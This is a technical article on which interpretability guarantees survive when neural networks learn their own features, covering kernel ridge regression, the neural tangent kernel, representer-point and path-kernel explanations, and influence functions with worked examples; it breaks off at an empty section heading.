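# Which interpretability guarantees hold when a neural network learns its own features

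## Fixed features, learned features and what a guarantee covers

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs by identifying which parts of the input or which training examples mattered, or what the model computes along the way. Most of these explanations rest on experiments. Some come with a guarantee, which is a proved statement about an explanation or an audit, together with the assumptions the proof requires.

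Proofs of this sort are easiest for kernel methods, which predict from features fixed before training. A feature is a function of the input that a model computes and uses. In a model of house prices, for example, one feature might be floor area and another might be floor area times distance from the centre. A neural network learns its features during training, so a proof that assumes fixed features may not apply to it.

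### Kernel ridge regression has one minimum

A feature map φ turns an input x into a list of p numbers, the values of p features. The kernel k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ is the inner product of two such lists and measures how similar the two inputs are. Given n training examples with labels yᵢ, kernel ridge regression looks for the weight vector w that minimises

L(w) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩)² + λ‖w‖², with λ > 0.

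The sum penalises errors on the training data and the last term penalises large weights. Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the φ(xᵢ). The gradient of L is zero exactly when (ΦᵀΦ + λI)w = Φᵀy. For any nonzero vector v, vᵀ(ΦᵀΦ + λI)v = ‖Φv‖² + λ‖v‖², which is positive, so the matrix has an inverse and the equation has a single solution w\*. A little algebra turns the resulting predictor into

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y,

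where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training examples and k(x, X) those between the new input and each training example. This form, a special case of the representer theorem, needs only kernel values and so works even with infinitely many features.

For any vector v, L(w\* + v) = L(w\*) + ‖Φv‖² + λ‖v‖², because the gradient at w\* is zero and the terms linear in v cancel. Every other weight vector therefore has a loss at least λ‖v‖² higher than w\* does. w\* does not depend on the starting point of the optimisation, the order of the data or the step size. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the loss is still convex, but if there are more features than examples, many weight vectors reach the same minimum.

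Suppose a model has two fixed features, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and two training points, x = −1 and x = 1, both with label 1. ReLU(t) is t for positive t and 0 otherwise, so only one feature is nonzero at each point. Ridge regression gives both features the weight 1/(1 + λ), about 0.91 for λ = 0.1, on every run.

### A network has many

A two-layer network computes f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Its hidden units serve as the features, and the output weights aⱼ combine them. Training adjusts the output weights and the hidden weights together.

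On the same two points, a network with two hidden units and no biases fits the labels exactly with hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), computing |x|. Swapping the two units gives hidden weights (−1, 1), a different setting that computes the same function and so also has zero error. If the loss were convex, every setting on the line between those two would also have zero error. But at the midpoint both hidden weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 everywhere and the squared error is 2. The loss is therefore not convex. With H distinct hidden units, there are H! orderings of the same solution.

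Swaps alone do not harm an explanation, because the set of features stays the same. A more serious problem is that different training runs can learn different features. For example, a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a·ReLU(wx), can fit x = 1 or x = −1 but not both. If training starts from a small positive a and takes small gradient steps, a positive initial w leads to aw = 1 and a unit that responds to positive inputs. A negative initial w leads to aw = −1 and a unit that responds to negative inputs. Both networks reach a squared error of 1, the lowest possible for one unit, but they disagree on every input except zero. The seed, which sets the random choices in a training run, therefore determines which feature the network learns. A ridge penalty on a and w would not favor either network, because it is the same for both.

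Stationary points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, also become more numerous. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose hidden units output zero at zero input. If any subset of a network's H hidden units is set to zero and the others are trained until their own gradient is zero, the result is a stationary point of the whole loss. There are 2^H ways to choose the subset.

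Empirically, large networks seem to differ less between seeds than the toy example suggests. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey and manifesto, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that networks with different initial weights, widths and architectures often learn similar internal representations, more so as models grow and improve. They add that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured, and that nobody yet knows the full range of settings in which it occurs. A high similarity score does little to support a proof that requires two runs to yield the same features.

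### When a network behaves like a kernel method

For weights θ near their initial values θ₀, a network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in θ. It is a linear predictor with the feature map ∇f(x; θ₀), which has one entry per weight of the network. The inner product of these gradients at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK); the empirical NTK is its value for one actual network. If the approximation stays good throughout training, then for squared error and small steps the final predictor is, as Simon and colleagues set out, kernel ridge regression with the NTK. Training in which the NTK barely changes is the lazy regime.

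The one-unit network shows the difference. For positive w, the NTK between the input x = 1 and itself is w² + a². Gradient descent with very small steps keeps w² − a² constant. Suppose training runs until aw = 1. If it starts at w = 10, a = 0, the kernel rises from 100 to 100.02. If it starts at w = 0.1, a = 0, the kernel rises from 0.01 to about 2, a factor of about 200. Both runs end with the same function and differ only in their initial scale.

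Simon and colleagues reproduce a larger version of an experiment first done by Chizat and co-workers. A network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden units. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the hidden weights grow and cluster around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls.

Width has a similar effect. If the output is the sum over n hidden units divided by √n, each hidden weight receives a gradient of order 1/√n and moves by about that much. This changes the unit's contribution to the output by about 1/n, and n such changes add up to a change of order one. So when n is large, the network learns while each unit barely changes. If the sum is divided by n instead, the output can change by order one only if the individual units do too, which takes a correspondingly larger learning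 rate. The features then move at any width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a standard multilayer network admits both infinite-width limits. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the initial scale, learning rate and width together determine the regime in practice.

The lazy regime is relevant in practice. Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that fine-tuning of language models, the further training of an already trained model, happens close to it. In the tests of *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), fully connected networks generally did better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks, the usual design for images, did better outside it. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) narrows the common claim that lazy networks learn no features at all, noting that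 one standard comparison covers a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity.

### Two meanings of "feature"

In learning theory, a feature is often an entry of the gradient ∇f(x; θ), and "feature learning" means that the kernel built from these gradients changes. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) uses this as its working definition. In interpretability, a feature is usually a direction in a layer's activations (its units' outputs), and researchers hope that the direction corresponds to something a person can name. For the one-unit network at positive x, the learning-theory features are the pair (wx, ax), while the interpretability candidate is the activation wx alone. The two counts differ much more in a large model, because the gradient has one entry per weight and a layer has only one dimension per unit, though the layer may hold more features than dimensions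 if their directions are not all at right angles.

A theorem about tangent-kernel features therefore does not by itself establish whether a direction in layer 12 represents French text. Learning theory itself has competing definitions of features. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compare three families of definitions, based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the kernel formed by a hidden layer's outputs, and directions in activations. They then ask whether the usual measures of how much feature learning occurred track how useful the features are.

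The experimenters trained networks on true labels and on shuffled labels, which leave nothing to generalise from. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the change in the NTK did not distinguish the two cases. For fully connected networks on staircase functions, which add up products of more and more input bits, a difference appeared after about 3,000 training examples. This difference disappeared when they rescaled the network's output, although the error on new data hardly changed. A large change in the NTK therefore shows that the features changed, but not whether they became useful.

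Kunin and colleagues observe that interpretability research lacks a theoretical framework that formally defines features and predicts when they emerge. Simon and colleagues hope for a theory they call learning mechanics, and they list a formal definition of learned features among its ten open directions. They report agreement only on a minimum condition, which is that the hidden activations on a given input must change from their initial values for feature learning to occur. A guarantee about features therefore has to supply its own definition, and it covers only features that meet that definition.

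### Why fixed features cannot simply take over

Finding a good feature map once and fitting a linear predictor on top makes the proofs much easier, but it performs worse than learning the features on some tasks. Göring and colleagues found that on staircase functions, ordinary networks beat their own tangent kernels by orders of magnitude from about 1,000 training examples on. On CIFAR-10, the two performed similarly until about 10,000 examples.

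Proofs of such an advantage used to assume a particular distribution of inputs. In *Invited Open Problem*, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked whether the advantage disappears when the learner must succeed under every input distribution. The measure used is dimension complexity, the smallest p for which some feature map into p dimensions lets a linear predictor reproduce every function in a class. In *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, Barzilai (2026) answered in October 2026 that the advantage can persist.

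The functions in Barzilai's proof take m³ bits as input, split into m blocks of m² bits. With m = 10, that makes 1,000 bits in ten blocks of 100. Each block has one condition of the form "bit 3 is on and bit 7 is off", and the output is positive if at least one block meets its condition. Any single feature map that works for every function in this class needs at least 2^(cm) dimensions, for some constant c > 0. The class comes from Patel's *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026), which showed that a specialised algorithm using statistical averages of the data can learn the class faster than this bound. Barzilai's contribution is to do this by training a neural network.

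His network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which reads a single block, so the division into blocks is built into the architecture. Training begins with one gradient step on the hidden layer. The algorithm draws a batch of examples and adds random noise to each unit's bias, separately for each example and only for this step. It then computes the gradient and moves every hidden weight with a nonzero gradient by 1 in the direction that lowers the loss.

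By chance, the noise leaves some units active on only a handful of positive examples. If such a unit also has a suitable output weight and initial values, the step raises the weight of every literal (a bit or its negation) that occurs in at least one of those examples. If the examples all meet the same block's condition, they contain none of the literals that would violate it, so the weights of those literals don't change. After the step, the unit's input is a constant minus the number of literals in the current example that were absent from those examples, plus a small random term. This count includes any literals that violate the block's condition. Barzilai proves that, for any input distribution, the batch very probably contains a suitable handful of examples for every block, and that weighted sums of the resulting units approximate the block conditions. Suitable units are rare, so the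 network has to be very wide.

For the rest of training, the hidden layer stays fixed and gradient descent adjusts only the output weights. The loss is convex in those weights, so a textbook convergence bound completes the proof. For a target error ε, the whole computation takes at most exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))) steps, whereas fixed features need 2^(cm) dimensions. For a given ε, the gap grows without limit as m increases.

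The comparison concerns large m, and both quantities grow faster than any polynomial in m. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without the injected noise, achieves a similar separation. The lower bound also applies only to feature maps that work for every function in the class, with the right sign on every input. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, relax both requirements and reach a very different conclusion. They prove that if mini-batch gradient descent with limited precision learns a class under every input distribution, then most functions in the class can be approximated well by a weighted sum of random features. The number of features needed is polynomial in the number of training steps, the number of weights and the inverse of the gradient precision. "Most" is relative to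 a prior distribution over the functions, and the random features may depend on that prior.

The two results are compatible. Fixed features may work for a typical function in such a class, but no one can guarantee that they work for every function in it, and an auditor cannot choose which function a network has learned.

Barzilai's second stage has a counterpart in any network whose hidden layer is held fixed, because the activations then form a fixed feature map. With squared error and a ridge penalty on the output weights, the fit again has a closed formula and a unique minimum. In the one-unit example, the squared error with w held at 1 is (1 − a)² + 1, a parabola in a, but holding w at −1 gives a different problem with a different answer. The proof covers fitting the output weights to given features, but not how those features were obtained.

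### What a proof assumes about training

The proof of a guarantee may assume nothing about training, or it may assume that the model is at a stationary point, that the minimum is unique, or that the features stay fixed. In kernel ridge regression, the features are fixed and the only stationary point is the unique minimum, so a proof can use any of these facts without further assumptions. When a network learns its features, each assumption has to be checked separately.

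Some proofs don't depend on how the network was trained. They treat its weights as fixed and establish a property of the function it computes, for instance that the output stays within certain limits for all inputs in some range. Such a proof holds even if the network learned its own features, but it covers only that one set of weights. Retraining from a new seed or training for another week requires a new proof.

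A proof that assumes only a stationary point can still hold for nonconvex training, as long as training reached one. In practice, runs often stop when the budget runs out, while the gradient is still nonzero. A stationary point can also be a poor solution. In the one-unit network, w = a = 0 is a stationary point, but it has a squared error of 2 and no feature.

The assumption of uniqueness is easier to overlook, because it is often implied by a phrase such as "the model that these data produce". Any claim about what the model would have been with slightly different data compares two training runs. In the one-unit network, changing only the seed can reverse the feature, so a difference between two runs may not come from the data.

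The assumption that features do not move holds exactly if the hidden layer is frozen and approximately in the lazy regime. For tangent-kernel features, computing the empirical NTK before and after training tests the assumption on an actual network. A kernel proof still nearly holds if a kernel value changes from 100 to 100.02, but if the value changes from 0.01 to 2, the proof describes a different model from the trained network.

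## Writing a prediction as a sum over training examples

In kernel ridge regression, every prediction is a sum with one term for each training example. If the model predicts the price of a house, one could list the past sales that raised the prediction and those that lowered it. The derivation assumes so little about training that much of it also applies to neural networks, but there the terms lose part of their meaning.

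### The representer theorem

At the minimum of the ridge loss the gradient is zero, so −2 Σᵢ rᵢφ(xᵢ) + 2λw = 0. Here rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the residual on example i, the part of its label that the model does not fit. Solving for w and taking the inner product with φ(x) gives

f(x) = (1/λ) Σᵢ rᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x).

Each training example contributes a coefficient, equal to its residual divided by λ, times its kernel similarity to the new input. In the model with the fixed features ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and λ = 0.1, both residuals are about 0.091, so both coefficients are about 0.91. The prediction at x = 2 is about 1.82, and all of it comes from the example at x = 1 because the kernel between −1 and 2 is zero.

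The representer theorem extends this beyond squared error. Suppose w minimises any loss that depends on w only through the predictions on the training examples, plus any penalty that grows with ‖w‖. Split w into a combination of the φ(xᵢ) and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder does not affect the training predictions, but it makes ‖w‖ larger, so it is zero at the minimum. The predictor is therefore a weighted sum of the kernel values k(xᵢ, x).

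Writing a prediction as a sum does not by itself explain it, because an explanation should also support conclusions about how the prediction would change with different data. The terms do this only in part. Suppose the training set contains x = 1 twice. Each copy then contributes 0.476 to the prediction of 0.952 at x = 1. Removing one copy lowers the prediction only to 0.909, because the residual of the other copy grows.

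Two exact conclusions still hold when the features are fixed. First, the prediction k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y is linear in the labels, with multipliers that depend only on the inputs, so we can compute the effect of changing a label without retraining. Second, retraining without an example that has zero residual returns the same model, because the gradient at w\* is still zero and the minimum is unique.

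### Representer points need only the last layer

A network's output is f(x) = a·φ(x), where φ(x) now holds the activations of the last hidden layer. The derivation above takes the gradient with respect to the output weights alone, so it works for any φ, including a learned one. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into an explanation method. For a loss averaged over n examples and a penalty λ‖a‖², example i contributes αᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x) to the output at x, with

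αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) · ∂Lᵢ/∂f(xᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. For squared error, αᵢ is again the residual, now divided by λn. A classifier has one such sum for each class, and it gives the score of that class before the network converts scores to probabilities. Training examples with large positive terms are "excitatory" for the class, and those with large negative terms are "inhibitory".

The theorem of Yeh and colleagues assumes a stationary point of the whole loss, with a penalty on the output weights only. A ReLU network may have no useful point of this kind. Doubling the weights and biases of the last hidden layer and halving the output weights leaves the function unchanged but cuts the penalty by three quarters, so training can always lower the loss further unless the output weights are zero. But the proof uses only the gradient with respect to the output weights, so the theorem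 still holds if we freeze the hidden layers and refit the output weights until that gradient is zero.

For the one-unit network a·ReLU(wx), trained on the same two points, the identity holds exactly whether w starts positive or negative, but the starting sign determines which example contributes to predictions. With a penalty of 0.1(a² + w²) and a positive start, training ends at a = w ≈ 0.949. The network then outputs 0.9x for positive x and 0 otherwise, leaving residuals of 0.1 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1. At x = 2 the output is 1.8, all of it from the x = 1 term in the sum. The example at x = −1 has a coefficient ten times larger, but it contributes nothing to any prediction because its feature is zero. If w starts negative, the two examples switch roles and the output at x = 2 is 0.

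The two conclusions about changed data no longer hold for the network. Its features depend on all the training labels, so changing a label also changes the prediction through φ. In the run with positive w, raising the label at x = 1 by a small δ and retraining raises the output at x = 2 by 2δ. The ridge formula with w frozen gives only 1.8δ because it leaves out the change in w.

*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formula for how a prediction responds to a training label, under squared error with a ridge penalty on all the weights. The derivative of the prediction at input j with respect to the label of example k is (1/n) gⱼᵀH⁻¹gₖ, where gⱼ and gₖ are the gradients of the predictions at j and k with respect to every weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the penalised loss. If the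 features are fixed, this reduces to the ridge formula. In a network, H has an additional term for the curvature of the model, weighted by the residuals. The formula holds at a minimum where H is positive definite, for label changes small enough that retraining stays near the same solution. A representer term contains neither H nor the gradients of the earlier layers.

A training example with a coefficient of zero at the end of training is not necessarily dispensable, because it can have shaped the features earlier. If a network fits an example exactly, the example's coefficient is zero, and the trained weights remain a stationary point when the example is removed. But there may be many stationary points, and retraining without the example may reach another one.

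To explain an existing network, Yeh and colleagues refit its output weights to reproduce the network's own outputs on the training inputs, with a small penalty. They avoid full retraining because it could end at a different stationary point. The labels then no longer enter the coefficients directly, and each coefficient measures the remaining difference between the original and refitted outputs on one input. Running the same procedure on inputs the network never saw in training would also give a sum that is exact for the refitted weights. The sum therefore describes the frozen network and is not evidence of what the network learned from a particular example.

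For a VGG-16 image network on CIFAR-10, the refit took less than a minute, and the sums matched the network's outputs with a correlation of nearly 1. This confirms that the algebra is correct and that the refit converged. A test with retraining used logistic regression to tell cars from horses. The experimenters flipped 40 percent of the labels, then corrected labels in order of coefficient size and retrained. Ranking by coefficient size found as many wrong labels as ranking by influence functions, which approximate the effect of reweighting an example, and the retrained models were more accurate. But logistic regression has fixed features, so the test does not show that the coefficients work when features can change.

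Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on animal photographs. It misclassified 15 of 181 antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the strongest inhibitory examples included the same four training images, which showed antelopes next to other animals and had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant". These labels are worth checking when cleaning the data, but one would have to correct them and retrain the model to find out whether they caused the errors.

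The sum is also restricted to comparing examples by their last-layer activations. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, lists this as the method's disadvantage compared with influence functions, which use the whole network.

### Following the output through training

Another way to obtain a sum over examples is to add up what each one did during training. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) derives such a sum for any differentiable model. With very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights at the rate dw/dt = −∇L(w). By the chain rule, the output at an input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dw/dt. The loss is a sum over examples, so its gradient is Σᵢ L′ᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output f(xᵢ). Substituting gives

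df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ),

where Kₜ is the tangent kernel at time t. Integrating over the whole run gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

where f₀ is the network before training. Up to this point the argument needs no convexity and no stationary point.

To make this look like a kernel method, Domingos multiplies and divides each term by K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, which he calls the path kernel. The prediction becomes f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), where −aᵢ is an average of L′ᵢ over time, weighted by the tangent kernel Kₜ(x, xᵢ).

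The weights in this average depend on x, so the coefficient aᵢ does too. Suppose training has two halves, each lasting one unit of time, and L′ᵢ is −1 in the first half and −0.1 in the second, as the network learns to fit example i. For test input A, the tangent kernel with example i is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. For test input B, it is 0 and then 2. The path kernel is 2 for both inputs, but the example contributes 2 to the output at A and 0.2 at B, so its coefficient is 1 for A and 0.1 for B.

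Domingos concedes in a remark that these coefficients vary with the test input, unlike those of typical kernel machines, though he considers their role similar. This matters for a guarantee because any function g can then be written in this form, with any kernel that is never zero, by setting a₁(x) = g(x)/K(x, x₁) and all other coefficients to zero. The representer theorem is informative because it uses the same coefficients for every input.

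He also concludes that deep learning, like other kernel methods, relies on predefined features, namely the gradients of the model. But those gradients change as the weights change, and the path kernel is defined only once training is over, so nobody could have fixed it in advance and solved a convex problem with it.

Each integral is the total amount by which one example's gradient moved the output at x during this run. Unlike representer points, the integrals explain how the run arrived at the prediction. An integral does not give the effect of leaving its example out, because the weights would then have taken another path and every other term would have changed as well.

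### An exact sum for real training steps

Actual training takes steps of finite size, so Domingos's formula holds only approximately. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) removes this error. During one step, the weights move along a straight line from w_s to w_{s+1}. The training gradients stay fixed at their values at w_s, because those values determined the step. The gradient at the test input changes along the line, and its average over the line gives the exact change in the output. Adding the changes from all the steps to the initial output gives the final network's output.

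In each step, the coefficient of an example is the step size times −L′ᵢ, which does not depend on the test input. This answers the objection to Domingos but requires a separate kernel machine for every step. Merging them into one requires L′ᵢ to stay constant throughout training. For classification with cross-entropy loss, Bell and colleagues achieve this by treating the log-softmax, which turns scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its derivative is always −1 for that class and 0 for the others. Merging fails if the log-softmax is treated as part of the loss, or if the loss is squared error. Merging also makes the coefficients uninformative, since every example has the same coefficient for its own class and all differences between examples are inside the kernel.

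The construction also requires the network to start with the same output for every input, which the experimenters ensured by setting the last layer to zero. Training and test inputs need different feature maps, because the construction uses the gradient at the start of each step for training inputs and the average gradient along the step for test inputs. As a result, the kernel is not necessarily continuous.

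Computing the sum requires the weights at every training step, the gradient of every training example at each of those steps, and the averaged gradient at the test input. Bell and colleagues did this for two small networks, both trained on the full data at each step. One had a single hidden layer and learned to separate three classes of synthetic points, and the sum matched its outputs to machine precision. The other was a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The sum matched its outputs closely only when the gradient was averaged over many points along each step, and they used 200. They don't report how many weights either network had. For a network with a billion weights and 100,000 training steps, storing the weights from every step would alone take about 200 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

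Even an exact sum can divide the credit among training examples in more than one way. Bell and colleagues note that the straight line between two weight settings is a choice, and that changing the weights one coordinate at a time would reproduce the outputs equally well. The test gradients differ along the two routes, so the individual terms can differ even though their total is the same. A claim that one example contributed more than another therefore depends on the route, unless the steps are small enough that the route doesn't matter.

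### Fine-tuning close to the pretrained weights

If the tangent kernel stays nearly constant, these difficulties largely disappear. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, encourage this by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² on the distance from the pretrained weights θ₀. For the linearised model with squared error, setting the gradient to zero gives

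f(x) − f(x; θ₀) = (2/λ) Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀).

This is the ridge formula again, with the gradients at the pretrained weights as fixed features. The coefficients are the same for every test input, and a closed formula gives the effect of changing a fine-tuning label. The sum explains only what fine-tuning added to the pretrained output f(x; θ₀), not that output itself.

An actual network follows this formula only approximately. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues bound how far the network's outputs can differ from those of the linearised model. They assume squared error, gradient descent with very small steps, and a limit on how fast the network's outputs and gradients change with the weights within some distance r of θ₀. If λ is at least 2·‖f(X; θ₀) − Y‖·Lip(f)/r, where Lip(f) is the limit for the outputs, the weights never leave this region. With a smaller λ, the bound holds only for a limited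 time.

The bound grows roughly in proportion to training time, so it guarantees little about long runs. It also does not shrink to zero as λ increases, because the proof compares the penalised network with a linearised model trained without the penalty. A very strong penalty stops the network from learning, while the linearised model still fits the labels.

The experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They used the AdamW optimiser and cross-entropy loss, neither of which the theorems cover. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the SST-2 task is to classify sentiment. The gap below is the norm of the difference between the fine-tuned and linearised models' outputs.

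| Penalty λ | CoLA gap | CoLA accuracy | SST-2 gap | SST-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |

Strong penalties bring the two models closer, but on SST-2 a penalty of 0.1 or 1 leaves a larger gap than no penalty. The agreement is also far from exact. At λ = 10 on SST-2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is 0.43. If this is an average in natural-log units, it equals the divergence between a prediction made with full certainty and one that gives the same answer a probability of 65 percent.

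So the linearised sum can explain a fine-tuned prediction as fully as in the fixed-feature case only to the extent that the gap is small for that model. The Rahimi Afzal experiments do not establish that the gap is small for RoBERTa, and the theory does not cover fine-tuning without the explicit penalty.

### Eigenvectors of the trained network's kernel

The tangent kernel may still be useful after training has changed it. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) computes the empirical NTK of a trained network on N inputs and takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector ψ assigns a number to each of the N inputs and extends to a new input x as Σᵢ ψᵢK(xᵢ, x). This sum has the same form as the representer sum, but it defines a candidate feature instead of a prediction. Lin then checks whether the candidates match features known from other evidence.

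One network with a single hidden layer of 512 units adds two numbers modulo 29. Its known solution uses Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the inputs and of their sum and difference. The largest eigenvalues form two groups of 56. A group would score 28 if its eigenvectors spanned every direction in one family of these features. The first group scores 27.54 for the features of the first input number, and the second scores 26.53 for the features of the sum. Random vectors score about 1.8.

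The first match is present before training because each input number has its own input unit, and this encoding gives the kernel a symmetry that produces Fourier patterns. The second match is better evidence of learning because it increases during training, most quickly when the network begins to generalise. A one-layer transformer on the same task uses only a few frequencies, which depend on the seed. For this transformer, the leading eigenvectors matched the frequencies used in the particular run, with scores of 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4.

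Lin looked for 14 grammatical properties of the predicted next word in Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, using 1,024 passages from simple children's stories. She took the top 25 directions in each of the 18 layers, picked the best one for each property on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the property ranks above one without it. The eigenvectors beat principal components of the activations, the directions of greatest variance, on 13 of the 14 properties. The eigenvectors scored 0.994 for nouns and 0.758 for determiners such as "the", while the principal components scored 0.964 and 0.717. The eigenvectors lost only on third person, with 0.841 against 0.859.

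None of these networks is in the lazy regime, so no theorem predicts the matches. Lin describes the method as an empirical conjecture. She also calls the results correlational, because she did not test whether changing the network along an eigenvector changes its behaviour. For now, the eigenvectors suggest which features a network may contain, but they do not establish that a given prediction used those features.

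## Predicting what happens when a training example is removed

The representer sum gives each training example a share of a prediction, but removing the example would not lower the prediction by that share. Leave-one-out retraining measures the actual effect by deleting the example, training again and comparing the two models. Doing this for every example in a set of 50,000 takes 50,000 training runs, so researchers look for a formula that needs only one. Ridge regression has an exact formula, but the formulas for neural networks are approximations. Researchers took several years to work out what these formulas approximate.

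### An exact formula for ridge regression

The fitted values of ridge regression are linear in the labels: f(xᵢ) = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼyⱼ, with H = K(K + λI)⁻¹. The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ, called the leverage of example i, is how much the prediction at xᵢ rises when yᵢ rises by one.

Let f₋ᵢ be the model trained without example i. Now put the example back, but with the label f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) instead of yᵢ. An example with zero residual leaves a ridge fit unchanged, so retraining returns f₋ᵢ again. This means that f₋ᵢ is also the model trained on all n examples with one label changed, and linearity gives

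f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) + Hᵢᵢ(f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

Solving for the leave-one-out residual gives

yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / (1 − Hᵢᵢ).

The formula also holds for least squares without a penalty, provided the remaining examples still determine the weights uniquely.

A line through the origin fitted to the points x = 1, 2, 3 with labels y = 1, 2, 4 has slope 17/14 ≈ 1.214. It predicts 3.643 at x = 3, leaving a residual of 5/14 ≈ 0.357. The third point has leverage 9/14, and dividing its residual by 1 − 9/14 gives exactly 1, the predicted error at x = 3 after removing that point. Retraining confirms this, since the first two points lie on the line y = x, which predicts 3 where the label is 4. The ordinary residual is only about a third of this error because the third point pulled the original line towards itself.

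### The influence function

For other losses, the influence function estimates the same effect from a derivative. Let L(θ) be the training loss summed over all examples, and let ℓₖ(θ) be the loss on example k. The loss L − δℓₖ includes the example fully at δ = 0 and not at all at δ = 1. The derivation has four steps:

1. Assume that the minimum moves smoothly as δ grows from zero, along a path θ(δ). At every point on the path, ∇L(θ(δ)) − δ∇ℓₖ(θ(δ)) = 0.
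2. Differentiate at δ = 0, which gives ∇²L · θ′(0) = ∇ℓₖ. The matrix of second derivatives ∇²L is the Hessian.
3. Assume that the Hessian has an inverse, so that θ′(0) = (∇²L)⁻¹∇ℓₖ.
4. Extend the straight line from δ = 0 to δ = 1. The loss on a test example then changes by about ∇ℓ_testᵀ(∇²L)⁻¹∇ℓₖ.

Steps 1 and 3 are linked because, by the implicit function theorem, an invertible Hessian guarantees a smooth path for small δ. We can treat the result as a forecast of retraining only if we also assume that retraining ends on this path.

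Step 4 introduces error even in the convex case. For the line through the origin, the influence function predicts that removing the third point changes the slope by −0.077, while the true change is −0.214. The prediction is 5/14 of the true change, and this fraction is 1 minus the point's leverage. In least squares, the average leverage is the number of features divided by the number of examples, so the error is usually small when examples far outnumber features.

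*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence-function predictions with the results of leave-one-out retraining. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss was 0.999 for logistic regression with a ridge penalty and 0.03 for a small fully connected network.

One reason is that a network's Hessian often has no inverse. In the one-unit network a·ReLU(wx) without a penalty, every positive pair with aw = 1 has the same loss, so the loss is flat in some direction at each of these points. The usual remedy is damping, which adds μ times the identity matrix to the Hessian. This has the same effect as adding a penalty (μ/2)‖θ − θ\*‖² for moving away from the trained weights θ\*, so the damped calculation predicts what happens when the example is removed and the network is retrained with that penalty.

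### A smooth minimum that retraining does not reach

The formula can fail even when the Hessian is invertible and the minimum moves smoothly. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and the loss (θ² − 1)² − εθ. The loss has two local minima, near θ = 1 and θ = −1, and the one near θ = 1 is lower when ε is positive. Suppose ε = 0.1 and one training example contributes −0.2θ to the loss. Removing that example changes ε to −0.1.

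Training from θ = 0 with ε = 0.1 leads to the minimum at θ = 1.012. The second derivative there is about 8.3, so the influence function predicts that removing the example will shift the weight by −0.2/8.3, or about −0.024. This prediction is nearly right if training continues from the old minimum without the example, since the weight then moves to 0.987, a shift of −0.025. But if training restarts from θ = 0, the slope there has the opposite sign and the weight ends at −1.012, a shift of about −2, which is roughly 80 times the prediction.

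### The fragility debate, 2020 to 2023

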